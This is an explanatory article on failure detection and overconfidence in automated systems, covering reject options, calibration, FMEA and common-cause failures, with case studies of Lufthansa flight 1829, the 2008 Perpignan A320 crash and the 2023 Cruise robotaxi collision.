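# Failure detection and overconfidence in automated systems

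## What a failure detector does and what confidence means

Failure detection is the task of noticing that an automated system has gone wrong, for example that an aircraft computer is acting on a false reading or that a classifier has mislabeled an image. The detector, which checks for such failures, can be software, a second sensor or a person who reviews the results. Aerospace engineers developed formal methods for listing possible failures in the 1960s. A few years earlier, researchers working on character-reading machines had begun to ask when a machine should withhold its answer. Machine learning systems draw on both lines of work. They often detect failures by attaching a confidence score to each output and using a rule to send low-confidence outputs to a human.

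Failure detectors have particular trouble with mistakes that a system makes with high confidence. A detector that judges an output by the same signals that produced it is unlikely to notice when those signals are misleading. Explaining how often this happens and how to measure it requires a few concepts that engineers and machine-learning researchers sometimes define differently.

### Faults, errors and failures

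In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) tried to write down a minimum consensus on the terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

Suppose a spacecraft battery has a temperature sensor and a heater. The sensor gets stuck at a reading of 15 °C, which is a fault. While the battery is actually at 15 °C, the fault has no effect and is dormant. When the battery cools, the 15 °C still stored in the heater controller becomes an error. If the craft turns towards the sun in time, the error disappears without consequence. Otherwise, the battery grows too cold to supply power, and the power system has failed.

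The chain repeats at every level, since the failure of a part is a fault in the larger system that contains it. The chain can also start when nothing is broken. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system can meet its specification and still fail its users because the specification described the job badly. People may then recognise the failure only by its consequences. This matters for learned systems, because an image classifier can label a husky as a wolf without having a broken part. Machine-learning researchers call the wrong label an error, while Avižienis and colleagues would call it a failure. The phrase "high-confidence error" follows the machine-learning usage.

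Detection is noticing that the power system is in trouble. Classification is naming the kind of trouble, such as a frozen, drifting or missing reading. Attribution is finding the part or step whose fault started the chain. A low-voltage alarm detects trouble without classifying it, and a technician can recognise a frozen reading without knowing whether the sensor or the electronics behind it froze. The difference matters in practice because a frozen sensor calls for a switch to the spare, and a dead heater calls for something else. Attribution has no natural stopping point. A sensor might freeze because a chip locked up, and the chip might have locked up because someone chose a cheap one. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" in the definition reflect the need for somebody to decide where to stop.

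Avižienis and colleagues describe two ways a detector can fail. It can raise a false alarm, or it can give no signal when the service has failed. Engineers often call the second case a silent failure, but Avižienis and colleagues use that phrase only for a system that has stopped delivering anything.

### Listing failures in advance

Before a system goes into use, engineers try to list the ways it could fail. The standard method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A failure mode is a named way of failing, such as "short circuit" or "frozen reading". A failure class is a broader category of failures that share a mechanism, place or effect. A team goes through the parts one by one, fills in a worksheet row for each failure mode and ranks the rows. The example row below is invented, but its columns and scales follow NASA's *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*,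 a draft from the Goddard Space Flight Center.

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Battery temperature sensor; supplies the heater controller with the temperature |
| Failure mode | Reading freezes at a plausible value |
| Cause | Radiation locks the chip that digitises the signal |
| Occurrence (1 to 10) | 4: probability below 0.0005 during the mission |
| Effects | Local: reading no longer follows the temperature. Next level: heater stays off. Mission: more than a quarter of capability lost |
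| Severity | (3 for mission impact + 2 for lost time) × 3 for damage = 15 |
| Mitigating factor | Software discards readings outside the physical range |
| Mitigation (1 to 10, where 10 is none) | 9: less than a 10% chance that the design mitigates the failure |
| Risk priority number | 4 × 15 × 9 = 540 |
| Recommended action | Add a second sensor and compare the two |

The range check is nearly useless here because 15 °C is a normal temperature for a battery. A second sensor might lower the mitigation rating to 3, meaning an 80 to 90% chance of mitigation, and the risk priority number would fall to 180. Teams work through their lists in order of risk priority number.

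Suppose one burst of radiation locks both sensors' chips at the same moment. Both readings stay at 15 °C, so the comparison detects no fault and the heater stays off. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. Voting among three sensors has the same weakness, because two locked sensors outvote a working one. The row has no place for such a failure, because NASA's procedure assumes that failure modes occur "one at a time" and that all inputs to the system are within specification.

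Other failures are missing from such a list because nobody thought of them. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a military standard, defines an "undetectable failure" as a postulated failure mode that no detection method brings to the operator's notice. Even this category therefore includes only failures that someone has thought of. NASA asks teams to keep a dictionary of failure modes and to update it when they identify a new one, so the list grows with experience but lags behind it.

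The 1980 standard does not apply to software. NASA's draft does, but an analyst can enter very little for a learned classifier. "Wrong label" can go in the column for failure modes, but the column for causes would then have to list every input that might produce a wrong label. Even a complete row would only describe the failure in general, so an operator could not use it to identify which of today's outputs is wrong. For that, the system needs a judgement on each output as it is produced.

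### The reject option

That judgement usually takes the form of a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when an output is more likely to be right. A typical classifier computes a probability for every possible label, outputs the most probable label and uses its probability as the score. The operator sets a threshold. Outputs that score at or above it go through without review, and the rest go to a person or a slower method. Machine-learning researchers call this a reject option.

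In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) trace most of the work on the reject option to two papers by C. K. Chow. Chow wrote the first, *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), while working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read printed characters, many of them smudged or worn. Chow looked for the lowest error rate a machine could reach at a given rejection rate. The better-known paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives an optimum rule for rejection and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

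The rule comes from comparing the average losses from accepting and rejecting a label. Let an error have a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of *c*, and let the best label have probability *p* of being right. Accepting the label has an average loss of 1 − *p*, so rejecting it is better whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*. If the loss from a review is a fifth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 0.8. Above the threshold, the exact value of *p* doesn't affect the decision. For this case, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that it makes no difference whether the probability exceeds 0.88 or 0.96.

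All of this assumes that *p* is the true probability, but real systems only have an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed using a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an input, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous input lies in a region where the model cannot tell the labels apart or has learned the wrong boundary between them. A novel input is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. Confidence scores work reasonably well on inputs that fall between two classes, because the model tends to give those classes similar probabilities. They can do very badly on novel inputs, because many simple classifiers compute a probability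 that rises with distance from the boundary between two classes. A novel input far from the boundary therefore gets a score close to 1.

A separate detector that compares each input with the training data can catch inputs that are very unlike that data. It doesn't use the classifier's output, so engineers typically use it only to detect novelty, as Hendrickx and colleagues observe. A detector that uses the classifier's output can handle ambiguity, but it depends heavily on the quality of the confidence measure it uses.

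### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two senses. The first is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often outputs are right. If a system is calibrated, 90% of the outputs it gives 90% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of groups of outputs, since a single output is either right or wrong. A system is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the fraction of its outputs that are right.

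The other sense is ranking. When NIST, the American standards institute, tested character-reading systems, each character had a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0. NIST used only the order of these numbers, to decide which characters to reject first, so a system could have halved all its scores without changing its result. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every error gets a more suspicious score than every correct output, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

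A system can have good calibration or a high AUROC without having the other. Halving every score doesn't change the AUROC but ruins the calibration. A system that is right 96% of the time and gives every output a score of 0.96 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores don't help a reviewer decide which outputs to check.

Some methods, such as conformal prediction, guarantee a fixed error rate without relying on the model's own probabilities. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses, say 95%. With two possible labels, a system can accept only the sets that hold exactly one label and reject the rest. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the 95% does not apply to the accepted sets alone, and that several earlier papers got the error rate for accepted sets wrong. Suppose 40% of the sets hold both labels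 and none are empty. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so the 5% of errors all fall on the remaining 60%, and 8.3% of the accepted outputs are wrong. The guarantee also requires that the order of the examples carries no information, a condition that fails when the world changes after the data are collected.

### One hundred thousand decisions

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, 90,000 with a confidence of 0.99 and 10,000 with a confidence of 0.70. Decisions below 0.90 go to reviewers, who we optimistically assume catch every error they are shown. In the first case, the system is perfectly calibrated. In the second, only 97% of the decisions with a confidence of 0.99 are correct.

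| | Perfect calibration | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 90,000 accepted | 900 | 2,700 |
| Errors among the 10,000 reviewed | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| All errors | 3,900 | 5,700 |
| Share of errors that escape | 23% | 47% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The 900 in the first column are high-confidence errors, wrong outputs with a score above the threshold, and they occur without any overconfidence. When a score of 0.99 is calibrated, about one in a hundred outputs with that score is wrong, so 90,000 such decisions produce about 900 errors. Only a higher threshold would catch them, and here that would mean reviewing everything.

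Overconfidence of two percentage points triples the number of errors the detector accepts, and nearly half of all errors pass. In selective prediction, coverage is the share of outputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Here coverage stays at 90% while selective risk rises from 1% to 3%. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

Recalibration alone would not reduce the number of errors that escape review. If someone measures the 97% and corrects the label from 0.99 to 0.97, the system is calibrated again, but the same 2,700 errors still clear the threshold of 0.90. By Chow's reasoning they should, because that threshold implies that an error is ten times as bad as a review, which makes a 3% risk of error preferable to a review. The correction does let the operator estimate the number of escaped errors without checking any answers, by multiplying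 90,000 by 0.03 to get 2,700. The overconfident scores would have given 90,000 times 0.01, or 900, which is a third of the true number.

The reviewers would not notice the overconfidence. In both cases they receive 10,000 decisions and find 3,000 errors, as a confidence of 0.70 predicts. The evidence of overconfidence is entirely in the accepted decisions, which nobody reviews. To find it, someone has to check a random sample of them by means that do not depend on the score. In a sample of 1,000, a calibrated system would have about 10 errors and the overconfident system about 30.

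## The airliner that rejected its working sensor (Lufthansa flight 1829, 2014)

A sensor reading usually comes without a confidence score, so engineers check it against an expected value. They call the difference the residual, and a detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. If a battery sensor shows 15 °C while a model of the spacecraft's heat flow predicts 4 °C, the residual is 11 °C. The threshold must allow for sensor noise and prediction errors. The detector would raise false alarms constantly at a threshold of 1 °C and would miss this fault at 20 °C.

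The expected value can come from a calculation, as it does here, or from several sensors measuring the same quantity. With three sensors, a computer can compare the readings and discard one that disagrees. This works well as long as most of the sensors are right. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 froze in nearly the same position, and the flight computers discarded the third, which was working.

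### How the A321 limits its angle of attack

The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls. The A321 measures the angle with three small vanes that align with the airflow. Each vane feeds its own air data unit, which passes the value to the computers that move the control surfaces.

The *Interim Report* (2015) of the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) describes the logic using information from Airbus. The computers calculate the mean of the three angles and reject any unit whose value differs from the mean by more than a set threshold. They use all three values only for this check. As long as units 1 and 2 pass it, the computers use only those two units' values to control the aircraft.

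A protection function uses the measured angle of attack to keep the wing from stalling. It has two limits, AlphaProt and the higher AlphaMax, and both fall as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. The protection starts when the measured angle reaches AlphaProt if the autopilot is off, or one degree above AlphaProt if it is on. The position of the pilot's sidestick then sets the target angle of attack, which is AlphaProt if the pilot releases the stick and AlphaMax if the pilot pulls it fully back.

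All of this happens in Normal Law, the mode in which every protection is available. If the computers lose too many of their inputs, they switch to Alternate Law, which keeps only some of the protections, or to Direct Law, which has none.

### The flight by the clock

The aircraft took off in rain at 0748 local time with 109 people on board. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* identifies the flight as a Lufthansa service from Bilbao to Munich. The flight recorder shows a constant angle of 4.2° for sensor 1 from 0756 and 4.6° for sensor 2 from 0757. In its analysis, Airbus put both angles at 4.5° and attributed the blockage to freezing at about 19,500 feet, where the air was at −35 °C.

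For several minutes the frozen values were plausible for a climb, and all three units passed the check. But the Mach number rose as the aircraft climbed, which lowered AlphaProt towards the frozen readings. The pilots could see this on their airspeed display, which shows the limits as speeds. The commander noticed the band for AlphaProt growing unusually fast, and the co-pilot reduced the rate of climb so the aircraft could accelerate.

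At 0803:52 the co-pilot switched off the autopilot. AlphaProt was then 4.2°, and the computers had a measured angle of 4.5°, so the protection activated at once and commanded the nose down. If the autopilot had stayed on, the protection would not have activated until the measured angle reached 5.2°.

The measured angle stayed the same however far the nose dropped, so the computers kept commanding the nose further down. With working vanes, the measured angle would have dropped to 4.2° and the command would have ended. The co-pilot pulled the stick back by up to three quarters of its travel over 15 seconds, but the nose still went from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the commander took over and pulled the stick all the way back, which stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where it began.

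The computers rejected unit 3 at 0804:54, a minute after the dive had begun, so the rejection did not cause the dive. The computers had used units 1 and 2 for control from the start because both had passed the check. The rejection misled everyone on board and on the ground about the fault.

The aircraft now flew level only while a pilot held the stick back more than halfway. The crew checked the airspeed against the handbook values for that pitch and engine power and found it correct. The handbook had no procedure for the situation. They reset two other flight computers in turn, without effect.

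At 0811 the aircraft had automatically sent the airline's technicians a message with the angles from all three sensors. At 0831 the crew described the problem by telex and reported that the fault display showed "PH6 AOA3", a failure message for angle-of-attack sensor 3. The technicians replied that the crew should look up the three angles and, if necessary, switch off unit 3. The crew did so at 0836. This changed nothing because the computers had already stopped using the unit, and the crew switched it back on.

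The technicians then looked at the angle readings. At 0852, about 41 minutes after the automatic message, they wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen and might be reporting too high an angle. They suggested switching off units 1 and 2, then wrote five minutes later that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough. The crew switched off unit 2 at 0859. With unit 3 already rejected, the control computers had only one unit left, so they changed to Alternate Law, which turned off the protection. The commander could let go of the stick, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed at 0949.

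Unit 1 was still delivering its frozen value at that point. The crew had solved the problem by disabling the function that acted on the bad data, which did not require a correct reading.

### What the comparison measured

The computers check how far each sensor's reading is from the mean of all three. If two sensors read *a* and one reads *b*, the mean is (2*a* + *b*)/3. The two matching readings are each one third of the gap between *a* and *b* from the mean, and the odd reading is two thirds of the gap from it. As the gap grows, the odd sensor always crosses the threshold first, even if it is the only one that is right.

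The frozen value in the table below comes from Airbus's analysis. The real angle and the rejection threshold, both 1.5°, are invented.

| Frozen at 4.5° | Readings of sensors 1, 2 and 3 | Mean | Distances from the mean | Sensor rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 4.5°, 1.5°, 1.5° | 2.5° | 2, 1, 1 | 1, correctly |
| Sensors 1 and 2 | 4.5°, 4.5°, 1.5° | 3.5° | 1, 1, 2 | 3, wrongly |
| All three | 4.5°, 4.5°, 4.5° | 4.5° | 0, 0, 0 | None |

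The second row would look the same if the real angle were 4.5° and sensor 3 had stuck at 1.5°. No threshold or averaging method can separate the two cases. Using the median instead of the mean makes the problem slightly worse, because the median is 4.5°, which is 3° from the working sensor's reading. The check measures agreement between the sensors, which is evidence that their readings are correct only if the sensors are unlikely to fail together.

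The case in the third row had already happened on an Airbus. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2014), a rule from the US aviation regulator for the larger A330 and A340, followed a report that all the angle-of-attack sensors on one aircraft had become blocked during a climb. The autopilot disconnected and the protection activated. A detector that only compares the sensors with each other would miss this failure.

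The detector on flight 1829 gave a correct and useful signal that something was wrong with the angle of attack, but it identified the wrong part as faulty. The technicians' first advice followed that diagnosis, and they didn't propose the opposite until more than a quarter of an hour later.

Crews can make the same mistake without a frozen vane. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated an A320 flight on which the airspeed readings briefly disagreed. By the time the pilots got to the alert, the speeds matched again, so they concluded that the angle-of-attack readings were at fault. The procedure for that case mentioned a risk of false stall warnings. On the approach, the crew disregarded a real one.

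### The same fault near Perpignan

Six years before flight 1829, two frozen vanes had the opposite effect and contributed to a fatal accident. On 27 November 2008, an A320 crashed into the Mediterranean off Canet-Plage, near Perpignan, killing all seven people aboard. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, reports in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* that the aircraft was on a flight to check its systems at the end of a lease.

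Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors, although the procedure required it. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), an account by two BEA investigators, explains that water inside the casings of two sensors froze in cruise. The vanes stopped at 4.2° and 3.7°, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA's final report.

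One item on the crew's list was to slow the aircraft down until the angle-of-attack protection came on. The captain pulled the stick all the way back and waited, but the protection stayed off because AlphaProt is well above 4° at low speed and the frozen readings could not reach it. Flight 1829 was flying faster, which lowered AlphaProt to the frozen value. The vanes were in almost the same position on both flights, but because of the difference in speed, the protection pushed the nose down uncommanded on flight 1829 and did not come on when the other crew needed it.

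The third sensor was working at Perpignan too, and it set off the stall warning at an airspeed of 99 knots. The captain added thrust and tried to lower the nose. But while the aircraft was slowing, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. The controls then changed to Direct Law, in which pilots must trim by hand. The captain did not do this and could not hold the nose down against the thrust. The recording ends 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

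The flight was a test of a safety function, and the airline had based its test list on an Airbus manual that includes precautions in case such a test fails. The manual requires at least 10,000 feet of altitude, but the crew began at about 4,000. It also requires a briefing beforehand on the minimum speeds for the aircraft's weight and configuration. That briefing would have given the crew a minimum speed that didn't depend on the vanes, and they could have stopped the test when the aircraft slowed below it. The minimum speeds on their display couldn't serve this purpose, because the aircraft computed them from the blocked sensors. When the captain asked for the speeds, the pilot with the list told him to pull back until the protection came on.

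### A procedure, new sensors and new software

Airbus sent operators of the A320 family a crew procedure on 8 December 2014, a month after flight 1829, and the European regulator made it mandatory the next day. If the protection pushes the nose down without reason, the crew switches off any two of the three air data units, which puts the aircraft into Alternate Law. The procedure doesn't depend on knowing which sensors have frozen, so it still works when a fault message is wrong. The aircraft then loses some protections for the rest of the flight, and the crew still has to recognise the situation while the aircraft is descending.

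The second remedy was to change the sensors. The manufacturer had examined all three from flight 1829 with BFU investigators present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain a blockage. This would be expected if ice caused the blockage, since it would have melted long before the examination. The same kind of inspection before the flight would also have found nothing wrong with these sensors. A rule published by the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace certain sensors in the A320 family and test the heating of others.

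The third was better monitoring. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2016) required new software for the A320 family that could better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required a further monitoring upgrade, at an estimated cost of up to $10.3 million for 1,250 American aircraft.

On the larger models, the first software upgrade failed to detect some blockages. *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0028* (2019), from the European regulator EASA, reports this for the A340 and states that Airbus therefore developed another version. The US Department of Transportation published a similar rule for the A330 for the same reason.

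EASA's directive does not describe the algorithm, but a natural candidate is a check for values that stay constant when they should change. On flight 1829, almost seven minutes passed between the second freeze and the moment the autopilot went off. It is unclear whether such a check could have detected the fault in that time, because the real angle of attack may change very little in a steady climb. The only turn shortly before the dive had a bank of 15°, which in level flight requires about 3.5% more lift, or perhaps 0.2° of extra angle. A check sensitive enough to notice that such a small change was missing would probably raise false alarms on smooth flights.

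During the dive, the aircraft's pitch changed by 8° while two of the vanes did not move. A check for constant values would therefore very likely have identified sensors 1 and 2 as faulty and sensor 3 as working, though perhaps only after the nose had started to drop. At Perpignan there would have been much more evidence, since the vanes stayed still through a climb to 39,000 feet and a descent to 13,000. A vane that sticks and then jumps would be harder to detect this way.

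Several airlines had already searched their recorded flights for sensor readings that stayed constant when they should have changed, and BFU received the results. The airlines used different algorithms, which BFU did not know in detail, so it left the question of how often this happens for later in its investigation.

The same recordings could be used to test the check. An engineer can take a normal flight, overwrite two of the three angles with a constant from some moment on, and measure how long the check takes to react. Running the check on the unaltered flights gives the rate of false alarms. The recorder from flight 1829 held 261 hours of data. If the check raised no alarms in that time, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence only that false alarms occur less than about once in 87 hours. That is far too weak a result for a fleet, so a serious test would need recordings from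 many aircraft.

### Do redundant parts fail independently?

The case for three sensors rests on multiplying small probabilities. Suppose each sensor freezes on one flight in 100,000. If the sensors freeze independently, two will freeze together on about three flights in ten billion. A single shared cause that strikes once in ten million flights would make the double freeze more than 300 times as frequent. These numbers are invented, but in common-cause failures the rare shared event typically matters far more than the quality of each part.

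All three sensors on flight 1829 were the same model from the same manufacturer, and they flew through the same cold air. The FAA's 2016 rule gave A321s with that manufacturer's sensors in all three positions five months to install the new software, and aircraft with any other combination 25 months. On the A340, EASA later accepted the model only in the standby position among the older types. Mixing designs makes sense if they have different weaknesses.

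John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption for software. In the 1970s computer scientists had proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the system chooses its output by a vote among the results. This should make the system much more reliable if independently written programs also fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1985; journal version 1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

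Every program first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if any result differed. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. Most were more reliable than their programmers had estimated, so overconfidence was not the problem.

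If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input roughly 130 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight of the 27 programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100 against a threshold of 2.33.

Their counts also give an estimate of how much voting would help. A program picked at random fails on about 700 inputs in a million. With three programs picked at random, two or more fail together on about 37 in a million, compared with about 1 if failures were independent. Voting therefore still cuts failures by a factor of roughly 19, but independence would give a factor of more than 600. The real gain may be somewhat larger, because two programs that fail on the same input can get different results wrong, and a vote on each result could then still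 be correct.

The shared faults came from the problem itself. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which causes errors when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either fault. A common teacher did not explain the pattern either, since the shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

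The experiment used student programmers, programs of at most about 1,000 lines and a single problem, and Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other programs. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams work would do little to reduce such shared failures. The question has become practical again because, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out, language models make extra versions cheap to produce. Errors that the models share would still make the vote less reliable in the same way.

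A designer can't measure whether a given set of programs fails independently either, at least for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such systems need. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, a tester would have to run them for three billion hours without a joint failure.

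## The robotaxi that misclassified a collision (Cruise, San Francisco, 2023)

On flight 1829, a misleading fault display led the crew and technicians to focus on the wrong sensor, but people still decided how to respond. A driverless car has nobody on board to question a diagnosis. Its software classifies a failure, and that classification determines what the car does next.

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The software detected the collision immediately but classified it as a side impact, although the front of the car had hit her. Had the software classified the impact as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop. Instead, the car stopped, then set off again to pull over, which was its response to a side impact, and dragged her about 20 feet.

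### How the class selected the response

After a collision, a car can stay where it is or move out of traffic. Staying is safer for anyone under or against the car, while moving clears the lane and lowers the risk of another vehicle running into the scene. In Cruise's cars, the collision detection subsystem, part of the driving software, made this choice. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the choice depended on factors such as the other road users involved, the location of the impact and its perceived severity. The car pulled over in many cases and stayed where it was in others.

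Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the causes and published Exponent's analysis with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Exponent described the steps in more detail. The subsystem combined several streams of data and registered a potential collision when they exceeded a threshold. It then estimated the severity, using levels ranked by the likelihood of injury.

That estimate used two classifications, the type of object and the location of the impact. One object class covered motor vehicles and other large objects, and the other covered small objects and vulnerable road users (people outside vehicles). Exponent lists the impact locations as front, rear, left side and right side.

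### From the first impact to the final stop

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at about 9:29 p.m. A woman was crossing the street on the far side of the intersection against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking.

The Cruise software had tracked her for 35 seconds by then and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's, so it did not react. The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and she then fell face down into the Cruise car's lane. The software was now classifying and tracking her only intermittently. The car braked for an unidentified object a quarter of a second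 before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. The car could have avoided her only by braking at the moment she landed. Koopman (2024) objects in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car had earlier accelerated the whole time she was crossing its lane, and that the collision beside it should have been a warning. They agree about what happened after the impact. Exponent writes that an attentive driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

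The table gives the sequence in seconds from the moment the car touched her. The time of the remote connection comes from Koopman's reconstruction, and the other times come from Exponent.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her and the anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
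| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to find a stopping place |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote operators in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A diagnostic puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The subsystem located an impact by looking up the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. The tracks came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Most of the pedestrian's body was too close to the car and too low for the lidar to detect, and only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The tracking data therefore didn't match her real position, and the subsystem placed her at the side of the car.

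The subsystem correctly detected a collision but classified it using tracks that had been unreliable for about two seconds. The anti-lock brakes provided some evidence that did not depend on those tracks. They activated as the front wheel went over the pedestrian, a second and a half before the car stopped. Hard braking can also activate them, so this alone did not prove that someone was under the car, but it was a reason to doubt that the collision was an ordinary side impact. The car paused for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again.

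### The map error

After misclassifying the collision, the software selected an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the outermost lane and stops there. The car was already in that lane, so even this response should not have moved it. However, its map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software rejected the position and looked for another.

The dragging thus required two unrelated errors, and correcting either one would probably have kept the car still. In a failure mode and effects analysis that considers one failure at a time, engineers could easily have rated the map error as minor, since a misplaced lane edge normally just makes a car stop in a slightly different place. But a correct map would not have helped in an inner lane, where the same misclassification would have given the car a valid reason to move.

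### A wrong diagnosis that stopped the car

The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended early because one rear wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg and turning at a different speed from the others. According to Luu's published notes on the investigation, the software diagnosed a failed wheel speed sensor. But Exponent found no evidence of a sensor failure that could have contributed to the incident. The sensor was apparently reporting the wheel's speed correctly, and the diagnostic misinterpreted the difference.

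Cruise sorted such malfunctions into five degraded states, each with its own response:

| State | Malfunction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs service | Keep driving until the end of the day |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
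| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop, steering out of high-risk areas |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

Exponent describes the result as an immediate stop, but Koopman matches it to the gradual stop in the fourth row, which fits the three seconds the car took to halt.

The car misdiagnosed the cause as a broken wheel sensor, but stopping is the right response both to that fault and to a person under the wheel. The side-impact classification did harm because the correct class would have triggered a different response. To find out which confusions between classes are dangerous, a designer therefore has to compare the responses attached to them. If Cruise had assigned the supposed sensor fault to the third state, the car would have kept pulling over instead of stopping.

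A wrong diagnosis can cause problems later even when it triggers a safe response. A mechanic who trusted this diagnosis would replace a working sensor, and an engineer counting failures by class would record a hardware fault instead of a person under the car.

### Was there a class for "unknown"?

By default, the software treated any object it could not classify as a vulnerable road user, the class that calls for more caution. Exponent therefore concluded that the software's intermittent failure to classify the pedestrian had not contributed to the car's movement after the collision.

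Exponent's description of the impact location includes no such default. It lists the four sides of the car but no class for an impact the subsystem cannot locate. Cruise blacked out parts of the description, including the titles of its tables, so there may have been another class or a special rule. If so, it did not prevent the pullover on 2 October.

It is also unclear from the public text whether the subsystem measured its confidence in the collision's location. The text mentions a threshold for detecting a collision and levels for its severity, but neither measures confidence in the location. Without a known confidence score, nobody outside the company can establish whether this was a high-confidence error in the strict sense, but in practice the car treated the location as certain and acted on it without review. Koopman recommends assuming that Cruise's published reports present the company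 as favourably as possible, which is a reason not to fill the gaps with assumptions that favour it.

The reasoning behind Chow's reject rule shows how a measure of confidence could have helped. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives, and *q* is the probability that someone is in front of the car or under it, then staying put has a loss of 1 and moving has an average loss of 1,000*q*. The car should therefore stay put whenever *q* is above 0.1%, even if a side impact is by far the most likely explanation. The factor of 1,000 is invented, but any large factor leads to the same conclusion. A subsystem that passes on only the most likely location leaves out the probability needed for this decision.

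Koopman proposes a rule with a similar effect, that the car should not move until it has an unambiguous position for every vulnerable road user nearby, including any who might be underneath it. He also thinks a brief wait for remote assistance would have been justified. The wait would work like a reject option, with the remote operators as reviewers. The operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

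Cruise had reasons to get its cars moving quickly after light contact. Its cars had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, for which the company had been heavily criticized, and a long stop after every light contact would cause more such incidents. Requiring a long stop only after contact with a possible pedestrian would cause far fewer, because such contacts are rare.

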